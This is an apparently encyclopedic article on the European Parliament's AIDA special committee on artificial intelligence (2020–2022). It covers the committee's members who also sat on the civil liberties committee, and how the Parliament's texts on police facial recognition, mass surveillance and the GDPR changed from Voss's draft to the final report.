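# Civil liberties committee members in the European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence, 2020–2022

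## How the special committee was set up and who sat on it, 2020–2021

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired it from September 2020 to March 2022. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted its final report, which became the basis of the Parliament's resolution on AI of 3 May 2022. While AIDA was meeting, in April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Some of AIDA's members also sat on the Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which was preparing its own position on police use of AI. Their ability to bring LIBE's concerns about surveillance into AIDA's text, and from there into the law, depended first on who they were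 and on AIDA's powers.

### Standing committees and special committees

The Parliament does most of its work on laws in standing committees, each covering a fixed policy area. When the Commission proposes a law, the responsible committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft its report and lead negotiations on the text. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. The committee votes first, then the full Parliament (the plenary). The Parliament's negotiators must still agree a final text with the member states' governments. A committee can also write an own-initiative report, which states the Parliament's view but is not legally binding.

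The political groups, which are alliances of national parties, fill the committee seats. The groups in this period were the European People's Party (EPP, centre-right), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D, centre-left), Renew Europe (liberal), the Greens/EFA, The Left, the ECR (conservative) and ID (far right). Each committee has full members and substitutes. A substitute may attend and speak, but votes only in place of an absent full member of the same group. Each group also picks a coordinator, who speaks for it and organises its work in the committee.

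LIBE is the standing committee for data protection, policing, judicial cooperation in criminal matters, asylum and borders. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American policy institute, described it as having 68 members and being led by Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a former Spanish justice minister. LIBE had taken up AI before AIDA existed, holding a hearing in February 2020 on AI in criminal law, with predictive policing and facial recognition on the agenda. The hearing contributed to the report on police use of AI that the plenary endorsed in October 2021.

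Special committees have a narrower role. Under the Parliament's rules of procedure, they last up to twelve months unless the plenary extends them, and they cannot adopt legislative texts, as the European Parliament's *Parliament sets up special and inquiry committees and a permanent subcommittee* explained when AIDA was founded. AIDA could therefore recommend what a law on AI should contain but could not amend the Commission's proposal. A commentary by Research Professional News, *Special committees are the European Parliament's "agile" lobbying tool*, credited AIDA's advice with prompting the Parliament to call for more investment in AI research. This is evidence that AIDA influenced the Parliament's opinions, but not much evidence that it influenced law, because such a call is only a recommendation.

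### The bargain of 2020

AIDA began as part of a deal between group leaders. Klaus Welle, the Parliament's secretary-general, and Antonio Tajani, its former president, had promoted the idea of new special committees. Manfred Weber, who chaired the EPP group, took it up and pressed for one on cancer. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees*, the leaders of the three largest groups then shared out the posts in February 2020, with the EPP getting first claim on the cancer committee, the S&D on a committee on disinformation, and Renew on the one for AI and digital business. Members of several groups, especially the Greens/EFA, objected that the new committees might weaken the standing ones.

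The hardest point to settle was the AI committee's scope. The S&D wanted it to deal with AI alone, while Renew wanted a wider mandate for digital affairs. Petitjean and Fontana pointed out in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees* that the groups already held many own-initiative reports on digital policy and that a law on digital services was coming. A broad digital mandate would have overlapped with this work. On 11 June the group leaders decided against Renew, and Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees* reported that the AI committee would not extend to digital business.

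A week later, on 18 June 2020, the plenary set up AIDA by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. It gave the committee 33 members and a term of twelve months. More members abstained on AIDA than on the cancer committee (8) or the foreign interference committee (56), both voted on the same day, but the foreign interference committee drew more votes against (83).

The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020) gave the committee, AIDA, mainly economic tasks. AIDA was to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy. The fields listed for this analysis included skills, employment, tourism, agriculture, defence and e-government, but not policing, criminal justice or border control. AIDA was also to examine AI's contribution to "business value and economic growth", study the strategies of countries outside the EU, and give the standing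 committees an evaluation with common EU objectives for the medium and long term, including a roadmap.

The full text, published in Polish in the Official Journal as the European Parliament's *Powołanie komisji specjalnej ds. cyfryzacji i sztucznej inteligencji* (2020), does mention fundamental rights. Two of its recitals, the clauses that give the reasons for a decision, concern the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the challenges AI poses for privacy and data protection. None of the operative paragraphs gives AIDA a task based on those recitals. Three other paragraphs protect the standing committees. AIDA had to send them all its recommendations, for follow-up where they saw a need. Their powers, staff and resources stayed the same, and AIDA's final report could not prejudice their competences. Police use of AI therefore remained LIBE's subject. The recitals allowed AIDA to write about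 surveillance, but the decision did not require it to.

The Parliament later extended AIDA's mandate by six months. Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021) reported in March 2021 that nobody had objected to the extension, so the mandate ended on 23 March 2022, eighteen months after the committee's first meeting. The committee's size may also have changed. The plenary returned to the subject in July 2021 with the European Parliament's *Numerical strength of the special committees and the committee of inquiry* (2021). In the final committee vote, on 22 March 2022, 33 members voted and two more full members, both from the S&D, were present but did not vote, which suggests that the committee had at least 35 seats by then.

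### Officers and members

The groups chose AIDA's members, with seats in proportion to each group's size, as The Parliament Magazine explained. At the founding meeting on 23 September 2020 the members elected five officers, all by acclamation. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Procès verbal* (2020), give them as follows:

| Office | Member | Group | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Dragoș Tudorache | Renew | Romania |
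| First vice-chair | Miapetra Kumpula-Natri | S&D | Finland |
| Second vice-chair | Geoffroy Didier | EPP | France |
| Third vice-chair | Edina Tóth | EPP | Hungary |
| Fourth vice-chair | Birgit Sippel | S&D | Germany |

Renew's claim to the chair came from the February bargain, so the choice of Tudorache does not show that the Parliament wanted a civil liberties specialist in the post. But his first priority, according to the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, was AI that serves citizens' wellbeing, by which he meant both respect for their rights, without bias or discrimination, and a thriving industry.

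The rapporteur, Voss, came from the EPP. Two weeks before the founding meeting, the group announced that it had chosen Eva Maydell as its coordinator in AIDA and Riho Terras as her deputy (EPP Group, 2020).

### Who also sat on the civil liberties committee

Three of AIDA's leaders sat on LIBE. Tudorache was Renew's vice-coordinator on LIBE and led the group's work on AI there. Renew Europe (2020) quoted him in that role after the February hearing on police AI. He chaired AIDA throughout and later became one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs on the AI Act.

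Sippel was the S&D's coordinator in LIBE. A biography from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says her re-election to that post in 2022 was her third in a row (EDPS's *Birgit Sippel*), so she must have held it while AIDA was sitting. She was also rapporteur on e-privacy and on police access to electronic evidence. She had the most senior LIBE position of the three but appears least in AIDA's minutes. She attended the founding meeting and the last one, but her name is missing from the attendance lists of 1 March, 4 March and 25 May 2021 and from the roll call on the final report. Attendance is a weak measure of influence, since much of the negotiation over a report takes place outside public meetings, and Voss also missed two of those three sessions.

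Voss was a substitute in LIBE, according to the biography he supplied for the OECD (*Axel Voss*). His main committee was Legal Affairs, where he spoke for the EPP. In AIDA, he wrote the draft report, which the European Parliament (2021) issued in November 2021, and voted for the amended text in March 2022.

The special committee's chair, one of its vice-chairs and its rapporteur also sat on LIBE. They came from different political groups and did not all hold the same view of facial recognition.

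There is less evidence about other members. Karlo Ressler, a Croatian member of the EPP, was a full member of AIDA by May 2021, when he attended a hearing in person. The EPP Group lists him as a vice-chair in its conclusions on the committee's work, but he was not among the officers elected in September 2020, so he must have taken over a post later. He voted for the final report. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022) shows that Damian Boeselager of the Greens/EFA and Pernando Barrena Arza of The Left voted as substitutes in March 2022, Boeselager in favour and Barrena Arza against. Neither appears on the attendance lists of the founding meeting or of the hearings in March and May 2021.

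AIDA's minutes do not show whether any of these three sat on LIBE in 2020–2022. Nor do they show this for Roberta Metsola (EPP) and Sergey Lagodinsky (Greens/EFA), who attended the founding meeting as substitutes. Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists Barrena Arza, together with Voss, on LIBE's team for the AI part of a package of digital legislation in 2026. But there had been an election and several reshuffles of committee seats by then, so the 2026 post does not prove an earlier LIBE seat.

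AIDA's minutes give members' other committees only for joint hearings, where the clerks listed those present under each committee taking part. That is why the minutes show Lagodinsky's seat on the foreign affairs committee. A joint hearing with LIBE would have produced a similar list, but the joint hearings described below were all with other committees. The overlap with LIBE is therefore at least three members and may well be larger.

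### Hearings and working papers

AIDA spent most of 2021 hearing experts, often together with a standing committee chosen to fit its mandate, and published working papers on what it heard. On 1 March it met the foreign affairs committee to discuss diplomacy and global rules for AI, and on 4 March it met the subcommittee on security and defence. The speakers listed in the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal* (2021) included the deputy secretary-general of NATO and a member of the United States Congress. Lagodinsky spoke at the first session, and Voss gave closing remarks at the second.

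On 25 May, AIDA held a hearing on jobs and skills with the employment committee, which the vice-chair of the women's rights committee helped to open. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 maj 2021* (2021) lists AIDA's next three planned meetings, with the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), the AI Caucus of the United States Congress and the agriculture committee. Of these, IMCO had the most bearing on the coming law. IMCO and AIDA questioned Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, about the proposed AI Act in a debate covered by European Interest's *MEPs debate new "AI Act" with EC VP Margrethe Vestager*. The agriculture hearing, on 14 June, led to the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI, Agriculture and Food Security'*. The Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on AI and the Data Strategy* (2021) followed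 a hearing on data sharing on 30 September.

Surveillance came up most directly on 15 April 2021, six days before the Commission proposed the AI Act. AIDA met that day with the special committee on foreign interference (INGE), and the meeting led to the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI and the Future of Democracy'* (2021). Tudorache opened by arguing that Europe first had to rule out undemocratic uses of AI at home, including mass surveillance and social scoring by the state. He then wanted an alliance of democracies to set common rules and red lines.

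The experts talked about what AI and social media do to public debate. In the first panel, Yannis Theocharis of the Technical University of Munich presented research on online abuse of politicians, which found that popular female politicians received more abuse than men and that much of it targeted their gender. Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund argued that platforms remove false content only after it has gone viral. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology came closest to a privacy argument. He said that platforms now hold more information about a person than a doctor or lawyer does, and often gather it without breaking existing privacy norms.

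The hearing was held with a committee on foreign interference, but two speakers on the second panel, which dealt with disinformation, pointed to domestic sources. Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that domestic actors were behind the vast majority of online disinformation and political interference. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford cited surveys in twenty EU countries that asked who spread worrying falsehoods. The most common answer, at 38%, was people's own governments, politicians and parties. The paper's summary of both panels does not mention police use of facial recognition.

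That subject came up in the statements that the political groups wrote for the end of the paper. The EPP asked for "proportionate and human-centric" regulation and named privacy among the values to protect, but did not mention surveillance. The S&D wanted AI systems used in the administration of justice classed as high-risk, which would mean strict conditions rather than a ban. Renew called for clear rules against mass surveillance and mass social scoring by European governments, and the Greens/EFA called on all governments to fight both. Only The Left named a technology, demanding a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance and facial recognition and citing the support of 56 civil society organisations and 116 members of the Parliament. ID wrote about foreign disinformation, and the ECR contributed no statement.

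Four of the groups wanted limits on what the state could do with AI, but they had not agreed on what counted as mass surveillance. The Left's ban would cover a police camera that scans every face in a railway station for one suspect. Under Renew's wording, a government could argue that this is a targeted search and not mass surveillance. The paper carries a disclaimer that the groups wrote these statements on their own behalf, so the statements did not bind AIDA.

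AIDA held the hearing closest to LIBE's field, on bias in AI systems, on 30 November 2021. The background documents on the European Parliament's page for the *AIDA hearing on "AI and Bias"* (2021) included a report on AI by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to IEU Monitoring, the agency's director and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru both spoke. By then members were already proposing amendments to Voss's draft, with a deadline of 16 December.

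## The civil liberties committee's position on police use of AI, 2021

When Voss's draft appeared in November 2021, LIBE already had a position on police use of AI, which the full Parliament had endorsed a month earlier. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian S&D member, drafted the report as rapporteur. It was not binding, but its wording on surveillance had just won a majority, and AIDA's members had to decide how much of it to repeat in their own text.

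### What Vitanov's report asked for

The report did not oppose police use of AI in principle. In the resulting resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), members of the European Parliament accepted that AI could help against financial crime, online child abuse and some kinds of cybercrime. They wanted any AI system used by police or courts that could significantly affect people's lives to be classed as high-risk, with a compulsory assessment of its effect on fundamental rights before use. They wanted stricter limits on biometric surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing.

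Biometric data are measurements of the body that can identify a person, such as an image of the face. Members asked the Commission to ban any processing of such data for law enforcement "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces", through new laws or, if necessary, legal action against member states. They also asked it to stop funding biometric research likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance. They criticised iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested a lie detector for travellers in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Travellers answered a computer's questions in front of a webcam before their trip, and software analysed 38 small facial movements.

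The ban's scope depends on the meaning of mass surveillance, which the resolution never properly defines. Elsewhere, members wrote that mass surveillance by definition fails the tests of necessity and proportionality. A government could therefore avoid the ban by calling its own cameras necessary and proportionate, the same loophole as in Renew's statement of April 2021.

The moratorium on facial recognition is easier to apply and in one respect wider. It covers police systems that identify people by their faces, whether or not the cameras are in a public place. Detectives would have to stop running suspects' photographs through databases. The only exception is for identifying victims of crime. The moratorium would last until technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, results were free of bias, the law provided strict safeguards and democratic oversight, and empirical evidence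 showed that the technology was necessary and proportionate. Members set no end date, and since few systems produce results entirely free of bias, the pause could have lasted a very long time.

Members wanted a permanent ban on automated recognition in public places of other bodily features, including gait, voice, fingerprints and DNA. They left open the possibility that the police could later use facial recognition there, provided this did not amount to mass surveillance. They also wanted to stop the police from using private face databases such as Clearview AI, which held more than three billion pictures taken from social networks and other websites.

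On predictive policing, the resolution "opposes" using AI to identify likely offenders from their past behaviour, group membership or location. This wording is softer than the call for a ban on biometric surveillance. The main argument is that police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it happens. A program trained on them can therefore send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and the new records will then seem to confirm the prediction.

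Members also relied on what LIBE's delegation heard in the United States in February 2020. The police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told the delegation that they had dropped predictive policing as ineffective and discriminatory and turned to community policing. The resolution says this led to a fall in crime, and in the same paragraph criticises predictive systems for being unable to tell correlation from cause. The fall in crime is weak evidence, because crime rates change for many reasons and the resolution cites no study that separates them.

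### The case for police use under safeguards

The plenary debated the report on 4 October 2021. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021), Tom Vandenkendelaere, the EPP's main speaker, wanted to judge each use of AI in its context instead of banning a whole technology. He would let police use facial recognition in public places if it was necessary and proportionate, limited in time and place, and subject to democratic oversight and, where needed, prior legal authorisation. Tomislav Sokol had three situations in mind: the search for a missing child, a specific and immediate terrorist threat, and the search for someone suspected of a serious crime. The Commission had taken a similar position in its proposed AI Act, which prohibited live biometric identification in public places but allowed some exceptions.

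The argument behind this was that a ban also deprives people of rights. A victim has a right to justice, and an offender whom the police could have found but did not may harm someone else. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, told the debate that police in one German state had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in a single year's child abuse investigations. One officer looking at a picture every second, eight hours a day, would have needed more than 2,000 years to go through it, she said. Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP added that such work puts a heavy psychological strain on the people who do it.

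Several of these examples had little to do with what Vitanov wanted to ban. Sorting seized images is not surveillance of a public place, and the moratorium expressly allowed the police to identify victims, though not perpetrators. Johansson also described how the Dutch police caught the suspected killers of the journalist Peter R. de Vries within an hour, but they used cameras and part of a number plate, not biometrics.

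Fabienne Keller, a French member of Renew, told the plenary that facial recognition had helped investigators to identify, locate and arrest suspects after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The moratorium would have stopped the police from using it in this way. Maite Pagazaurtundúa, also of Renew, said she had doubts about the paragraph on the moratorium. Both still wanted strict judicial control.

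### The case for a ban

Brando Benifei, who spoke for the S&D and was drafting IMCO's report on the AI Act, wanted to delete the Commission's proposed exceptions. He thought the risk of abuse was too great, because some governments and cities care less than others about the separation of powers, and a judge's authorisation protects people only where judges are independent. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens/EFA, likewise argued that journalists cannot work safely if the people they investigate can find out where they go and whom they meet. Two journalists had been murdered in the EU that year.

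Vitanov argued that people at a demonstration normally have a kind of group anonymity, and that those who know a camera could identify everyone there may stay at home. This harm can occur even if the system makes no mistakes. The EU's data protection authorities had reached a similar view earlier in 2021. According to *Historic moment*, a press release by Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur Patrick Breyer, they wanted a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public places because of its effect on free expression, assembly and movement.

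The second argument was about errors. Vitanov cited the American Civil Liberties Union, which had told the US Congress in 2019 that facial recognition made more mistakes with people of colour. Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when it searches a large crowd for a few people, as the resolution mentions in its recitals. If cameras in a railway station scan 100,000 faces a day, one of which belongs to a wanted man, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, the police will receive about a hundred false alerts and at most one correct one. Johansson replied that experts must confirm every match before anyone acts on it. That should prevent many wrongful arrests, but the cameras would still scan everyone in the station.

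These two arguments lead to different rules. A moratorium makes sense if the problem is errors, since the technology may improve. But improvement makes the loss of anonymity worse, because a system that recognises everybody correctly is more effective for surveillance. Vitanov's report used both arguments, which helps to explain why it contained both a moratorium and a ban.

Supporters of a ban also doubted that live scanning was much use. Breyer argued that there was no example of real-time biometric surveillance preventing a terrorist attack. Keller's example does not contradict him, because the investigators in Paris were looking for suspects after the attacks. Judging by the cases members put forward, the argument for banning live scanning of public places was stronger than the argument for stopping all searches of suspects' photographs. Kim Van Sparrentak of the Greens/EFA noted that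 San Francisco and Boston had already banned biometric surveillance in public, so a ban was at least feasible.

Predictive policing divided the chamber along similar lines. Jeroen Lenaers of the EPP counted crime forecasting among AI's benefits. Eugen Jurzyca of the ECR objected to broad bans on AI decisions and wanted an honest comparison with human ones, citing New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention as a success. Vitanov answered that a system which profiles people as criminals before they have done anything undermines the presumption of innocence. He drew on the work of the campaign group Fair Trials, whose *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI* describes people in the EU, including children, whom the police had stopped, searched or arrested because of such systems. Comparing the accuracy of AI and human decisions, as Jurzyca wanted, would not settle this objection, since Vitanov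 thought it wrong to treat people as suspects for things they had not done, however accurate the forecast.

Tudorache, speaking for Renew, took a position between the camps. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass social scoring by the authorities but did not mention facial recognition. He wanted Europe to invest in the technology "until it is good enough to serve our values" and to give the police the best tools. Svenja Hahn, from the same group, was blunter, calling mass surveillance by facial recognition in public places unacceptable and accusing the EPP of putting its surveillance dreams above fundamental rights.

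### How members voted

LIBE adopted the report on 29 June 2021, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. The committee's text contained the ban in the wording that the plenary later adopted. Patrick Breyer's *“Artificial intelligence” for law enforcement?* called it a compromise text, so several groups had agreed on the words "that leads to mass surveillance" before the vote. These words probably made the ban easier to support, but they also left the ban's scope open.

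In plenary, EPP members tried to amend the paragraphs on predictive policing, the moratorium and the ban. Zarzalejos said their amendments would replace absolute prohibitions with guarantees such as prior authorisation by a judge. Mangin reports in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* that the plenary rejected the amendments on 5 October. The vote count for the whole resolution, which is dated 6 October, comes from Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's files.

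| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBE, adoption of the report | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Plenary, amendment to delete the call for a ban | 259 | 403 | 30 |
| Plenary, adoption of the resolution | 377 | 248 | 62 |

More members voted to keep the call for a ban than voted for the resolution as a whole. At least 26 of those who voted to keep it did not then vote for the resolution.

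Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, reported how the groups divided in the plenary's roll-call vote. Every S&D, Renew and Greens/EFA member who voted supported the resolution, while all but seven of the EPP members who voted opposed it. Tudorache, Sippel and Kumpula-Natri must have voted in favour if they took part. Voss and AIDA's other EPP members very probably voted against, though Rogal did not name the seven exceptions. Renew was more united in the vote than in the debate, where Keller and Pagazaurtundúa had sounded closer to the EPP.

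AIDA's chair and rapporteur both had seats on LIBE, and their groups had just taken opposite sides on LIBE's main text about AI. Five speakers in the October debate (Benifei, García Del Blanco, Hahn, Tudorache and Van Sparrentak) spoke again when AIDA's own report reached the plenary.

### The wider mandate for Europol

LIBE was also responsible for a law that gave the police more room to use AI. In 2020 the Commission had proposed widening the mandate of Europol, the EU police agency that supports national forces in their investigations. The new rules covered Europol's cooperation with private parties such as companies, its processing of personal data for criminal investigations, and its role in research and innovation, including the development of AI tools. LIBE's rapporteur was Zarzalejos, who had argued against absolute bans in the October debate. The plenary backed the proposal on 21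 October 2021, about two weeks after the vote on Vitanov's report, and returned it to LIBE for negotiations with the member states' governments.

Fair Trials' *MEPs fail to hold Europol to account* called the result a blank cheque for Europol to use and develop high-risk AI, and complained that members had only just recognised the dangers. This is a campaigner's description, and the two votes were partly compatible. Both texts would have allowed a program that sorts seized messages, but they would conflict over tools for recognising faces or predicting offences, where Vitanov's report called for restraint. The texts also differed in legal force, since only the Europol mandate was legislation.

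The Europol mandate came back to the plenary on 3 May 2022. According to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022), members debated AIDA's report that morning, voted on its resolution in the early afternoon and debated Europol later in the sitting. Tudorache and López Aguilar, the chair of LIBE, spoke in both debates, Tudorache as Renew's main speaker on Europol. Lenaers again represented the EPP, and Saskia Bricmont spoke for the Greens/EFA. The plenary held its final vote on the mandate the next day.

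## How the text on rights and surveillance changed, November 2021 to May 2022

Voss's draft of 2 November, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), came less than a month after the plenary had asked for a moratorium on police facial recognition. In paragraph 151, Voss recommended that police forces fight serious crime "through real-time facial recognition in select locations". He added that carefully developed algorithms might be more efficient and neutral than human officers. He listed Vitanov's resolution among the draft's references but did not mention the moratorium.

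AIDA's final text of 5 April 2022, the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), omits the recommendation. The words "facial recognition" appear only in the title of a study in the reference list. The committee dropped Voss's support for the technology but did not repeat the Parliament's call for a ban or a moratorium.

### From the draft to the compromises

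Most of Voss's draft was about economic competition, in line with AIDA's mandate. It had six case studies (health, the EU's climate programme, external policy and security, competitiveness, democracy, and the labour market), a comparison of the EU with the United States and China, and a "roadmap" of recommendations. When Voss presented the draft on 9 November, he warned that without action European values would be marginalised and European companies sidelined, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft 'Voss' report presented to European Parliament*. Police surveillance came up mainly in the chapters on democracy and security.

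The Parliament limits the length of draft reports, and Voss had cut many recommendations to fit. He put the uncut draft, which ran to 55 pages compared with the official version's 37, on his own website and announced that he would table the missing recommendations as amendments. This is one reason the text grew from 165 paragraphs to 304. It also makes the draft and final reports harder to compare, because a new recommendation in the final report may be Voss's own rather than a concession to another group.

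Members had until noon on 16 December to propose changes. They tabled 1,384 amendments, the last of which are in the European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021). Voss and the shadow rapporteurs, including Renew's Andrus Ansip, then had to turn competing amendments into compromises that several groups could support. By 10 February 2022, the negotiators had finished only the introduction and parts of the case studies, such as the one on medicine, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report debated*. They had less than six weeks left for the rest, including the recommendations on policing.

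AIDA adopted all the compromise amendments on 22 March, and the amendments they replaced lapsed. The minutes do not show who had proposed which words, so it is hard to credit a change to one member, but the original amendments list the members who proposed them. In the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2021), Pernando Barrena Arza and two colleagues from The Left proposed adding Article 16 of the EU treaty, on the protection of personal data, to the treaty articles at the start of the text. The final report includes Article 16, although other members may have wanted the same addition.

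Two more amendments concern passages that changed substantially. Sabrina Pignedoli, an Italian member without a group, tabled one on the misuse of personal data in paragraph 63 (the European Parliament's *Amendements 556* (2021)). Five S&D members, including AIDA's vice-chair Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, tabled the other, which is in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021). It concerns paragraph 104, where Voss had preferred a European AI board to a "costly new EU Agency for AI". The final report contains no preference between a board and an agency, only a call for consistent enforcement across the EU (paragraph 127).

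Neither Tudorache nor Sippel signed any of these three amendments. Voss is the one of AIDA's three known LIBE members whose influence on the text is easiest to document. He had argued against the position LIBE had adopted on facial recognition.

### Facial recognition and the police

Voss set out his case against bans in paragraphs 61 and 62. Many policymakers, he wrote, argued for "categorical bans" on certain AI technologies without first examining whether a ban was necessary and proportionate. Such bans could hold back European companies and might even harm security and fundamental rights. He named nobody, but the Parliament had voted for a ban of this kind four weeks earlier. He then described the collection of biometric data as potentially "highly appropriate and beneficial", and gave five examples:

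- searching databases of criminal suspects
- identifying victims of human trafficking
- keeping children away from pornography
- penalising illegal parking
- preventing welfare fraud

The stakes in these examples differ greatly. Vitanov's report had made an exception for identifying victims of crime, but few people would think a parking fine justifies the loss of anonymity in the street. Voss did not weigh the benefits against the intrusion case by case, though he wanted that kind of analysis from those who proposed bans.

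The final report contains neither the complaint about bans nor the five examples. Paragraph 87 now states only that AI that acquires biometric data "could be both intrusive and damaging or beneficial" for individuals and the public. Hardly anyone in the October debate would have disagreed with that, and it doesn't help legislators decide when the police may scan a crowd.

In his draft, Voss had asked for an assessment of necessity and proportionality before a ban. The committee kept and extended this demand in paragraph 86 of the final report, which calls for an "exhaustive" assessment before any regulation of AI. But in paragraph 85 the committee asks legislators to respect the precautionary principle, under which a government may restrict something before anyone has proved that it does harm. Both supporters of a ban on live facial recognition and opponents who wanted to wait for more evidence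 could therefore cite the report.

The negotiators also removed mentions of facial recognition from passages unrelated to policing. Voss had given "chess or facial recognition" as examples of narrow tasks that AI could perform (draft 12), and the final report has "chess or image recognition" (15). They also cut a warning that armed groups might fit drones with facial recognition (draft 40). The most likely explanation is that the groups had split over the subject in October and would have split again. With the subject left out, the EPP could support the report without accepting a moratorium, and the S&D and Greens/EFA could do so without endorsing live scanning.

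Both sides got something in the text on police use of AI in general. In paragraph 46 of the draft, Voss wanted the police to predict and counter the misuse of AI, and set three conditions: transparency, skilled staff and access to large amounts of data. Paragraph 59 of the final report covers all criminal activity, but its conditions are stricter and now include full respect for fundamental rights, strict democratic oversight and human oversight. It says the police should have "relevant and high-quality" data, where Voss had asked for large amounts.

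Five paragraphs (270–274) replaced Voss's recommendation on live facial recognition. In the first, members repeat that AI can help the police. In the second, they warn of automated discrimination and unlawful treatment, and urge member states to guarantee human oversight and recourse for people affected by AI decisions. The other three deal with cooperation between agencies. Members ask for more money and staff for the EU's innovation hub for internal security, and note Europol's role in developing AI tools, with respect for non-discrimination and the presumption of innocence.

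Human oversight and a right of appeal are remedies for mistakes, but they do nothing about the loss of anonymity, the other objection raised in the October debate. The five paragraphs also do not deal with predictive policing, which Vitanov's report had opposed.

### Mass surveillance and citizen scoring

The phrase "mass surveillance" does not appear in Voss's draft, but it appears in three places in the final report. In paragraph 88, members warn that AI can process information on such a scale that it "paves the way for mass surveillance" and threatens privacy and data protection. In paragraph 89, they apply the phrase to authoritarian regimes. In paragraph 215, on research, they ask the Commission and member states not to fund systems of mass surveillance or social scoring. This is the closest of the three to LIBE's position, as Vitanov's report had included a similar request about biometric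 research. AIDA's request is broader because it also addresses national governments, but it does not define mass surveillance any better than LIBE did.

The text also became stricter on citizen scoring, which gives people a general mark for their conduct that can affect how the authorities treat them. In paragraph 64 of his draft, Voss had objected to "unrestricted" scoring "on a large scale" by public authorities, which did not rule out a limited scheme, such as one confined to a single city. In paragraph 89 of the final report, the committee deleted both qualifications, extended the objection to private companies and individuals, and added border control to the areas of special concern. It also condemned European companies that sell authoritarian regimes biometric systems they could not legally use at home, whereas Voss had only drawn attention to such sales. The committee described scoring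 as "not in line with European values" but did not demand a ban.

Voss's draft was in some respects more critical than the final report. In paragraph 63, he wrote of "serious wrongdoing within the EU" and of private firms that collected sensitive data with little supervision and regularly sold it. He also noted that member states relied heavily on the police and on such firms for data. The committee replaced all this with the general warning in paragraph 88, which names no culprit in Europe. In a passage on pandemics, Voss warned against "excessive surveillance regimes" (draft 21), but in the final report the committee asked only for compliance with data protection law (26). On the other hand, he cited city-wide AI systems in China and Malaysia, which also manage public safety, as examples of what the technology could already do (draft 29). The committee replaced these with European cities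 (39).

The committee's strongest language on surveillance was about employers. Voss had been "concerned" about AI monitoring of workers (draft 73). In paragraph 80 of the final report, members condemned it, noted that it often happens without workers' knowledge, and concluded that it "should not be allowed". They did not use such strong language about cameras in public places. The Parliament had backed a ban on biometric mass surveillance in October 2021, so the difference probably reflects what the political groups could agree on more than a judgement that employers are the greater danger.

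### The GDPR as an obstacle

Voss had blamed data protection law, one of LIBE's subjects, for several of Europe's difficulties with AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to use it only for purposes compatible with those it was collected for. But developers of AI systems usually want as much data as possible and may find new uses for it later. The committee rewrote all four main passages on this conflict.

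| Subject | Voss's draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Health research | The GDPR's time limits, purpose limits and consent rules delay discoveries (25) | Legal uncertainty delays some discoveries, and more uniform application of the GDPR would help (35) |
| Data sharing | Autonomous AI is "at odds with" some GDPR principles (59) | Developers would benefit from clearer and more consistent guidance (75) |
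| Bias | "Overly strict data protection provisions" can leave too little training data (68) | Too little training or testing data can cause bias (93) |
| Data for developers | Companies struggle with strict data protection rules (92) | Companies lack data because the single market is incomplete (110) |

The final report attributes the problem mostly to how member states apply the GDPR, and no longer to the law itself. It therefore now calls for national authorities to interpret the law in the same way and to have more technical expertise (153). It also calls for developers to comply fully with data protection rules (134).

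Voss had a reasonable point about bias, though. To find out whether a system makes more mistakes with people of one ethnic origin, a developer needs data about people of that origin, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The committee suggested making as much non-personal data as possible available for training (94). That would help a company predict when a machine will break down, but it would be of little use for checking whether software treats people fairly.

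In paragraph 110 the committee also regretted the delay to the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality of electronic communications. Voss had complained only about long-pending proposals, without naming them. The change suited Sippel, the rapporteur on that law, but the minutes do not connect her with the addition.

### Competition and the dangers of AI

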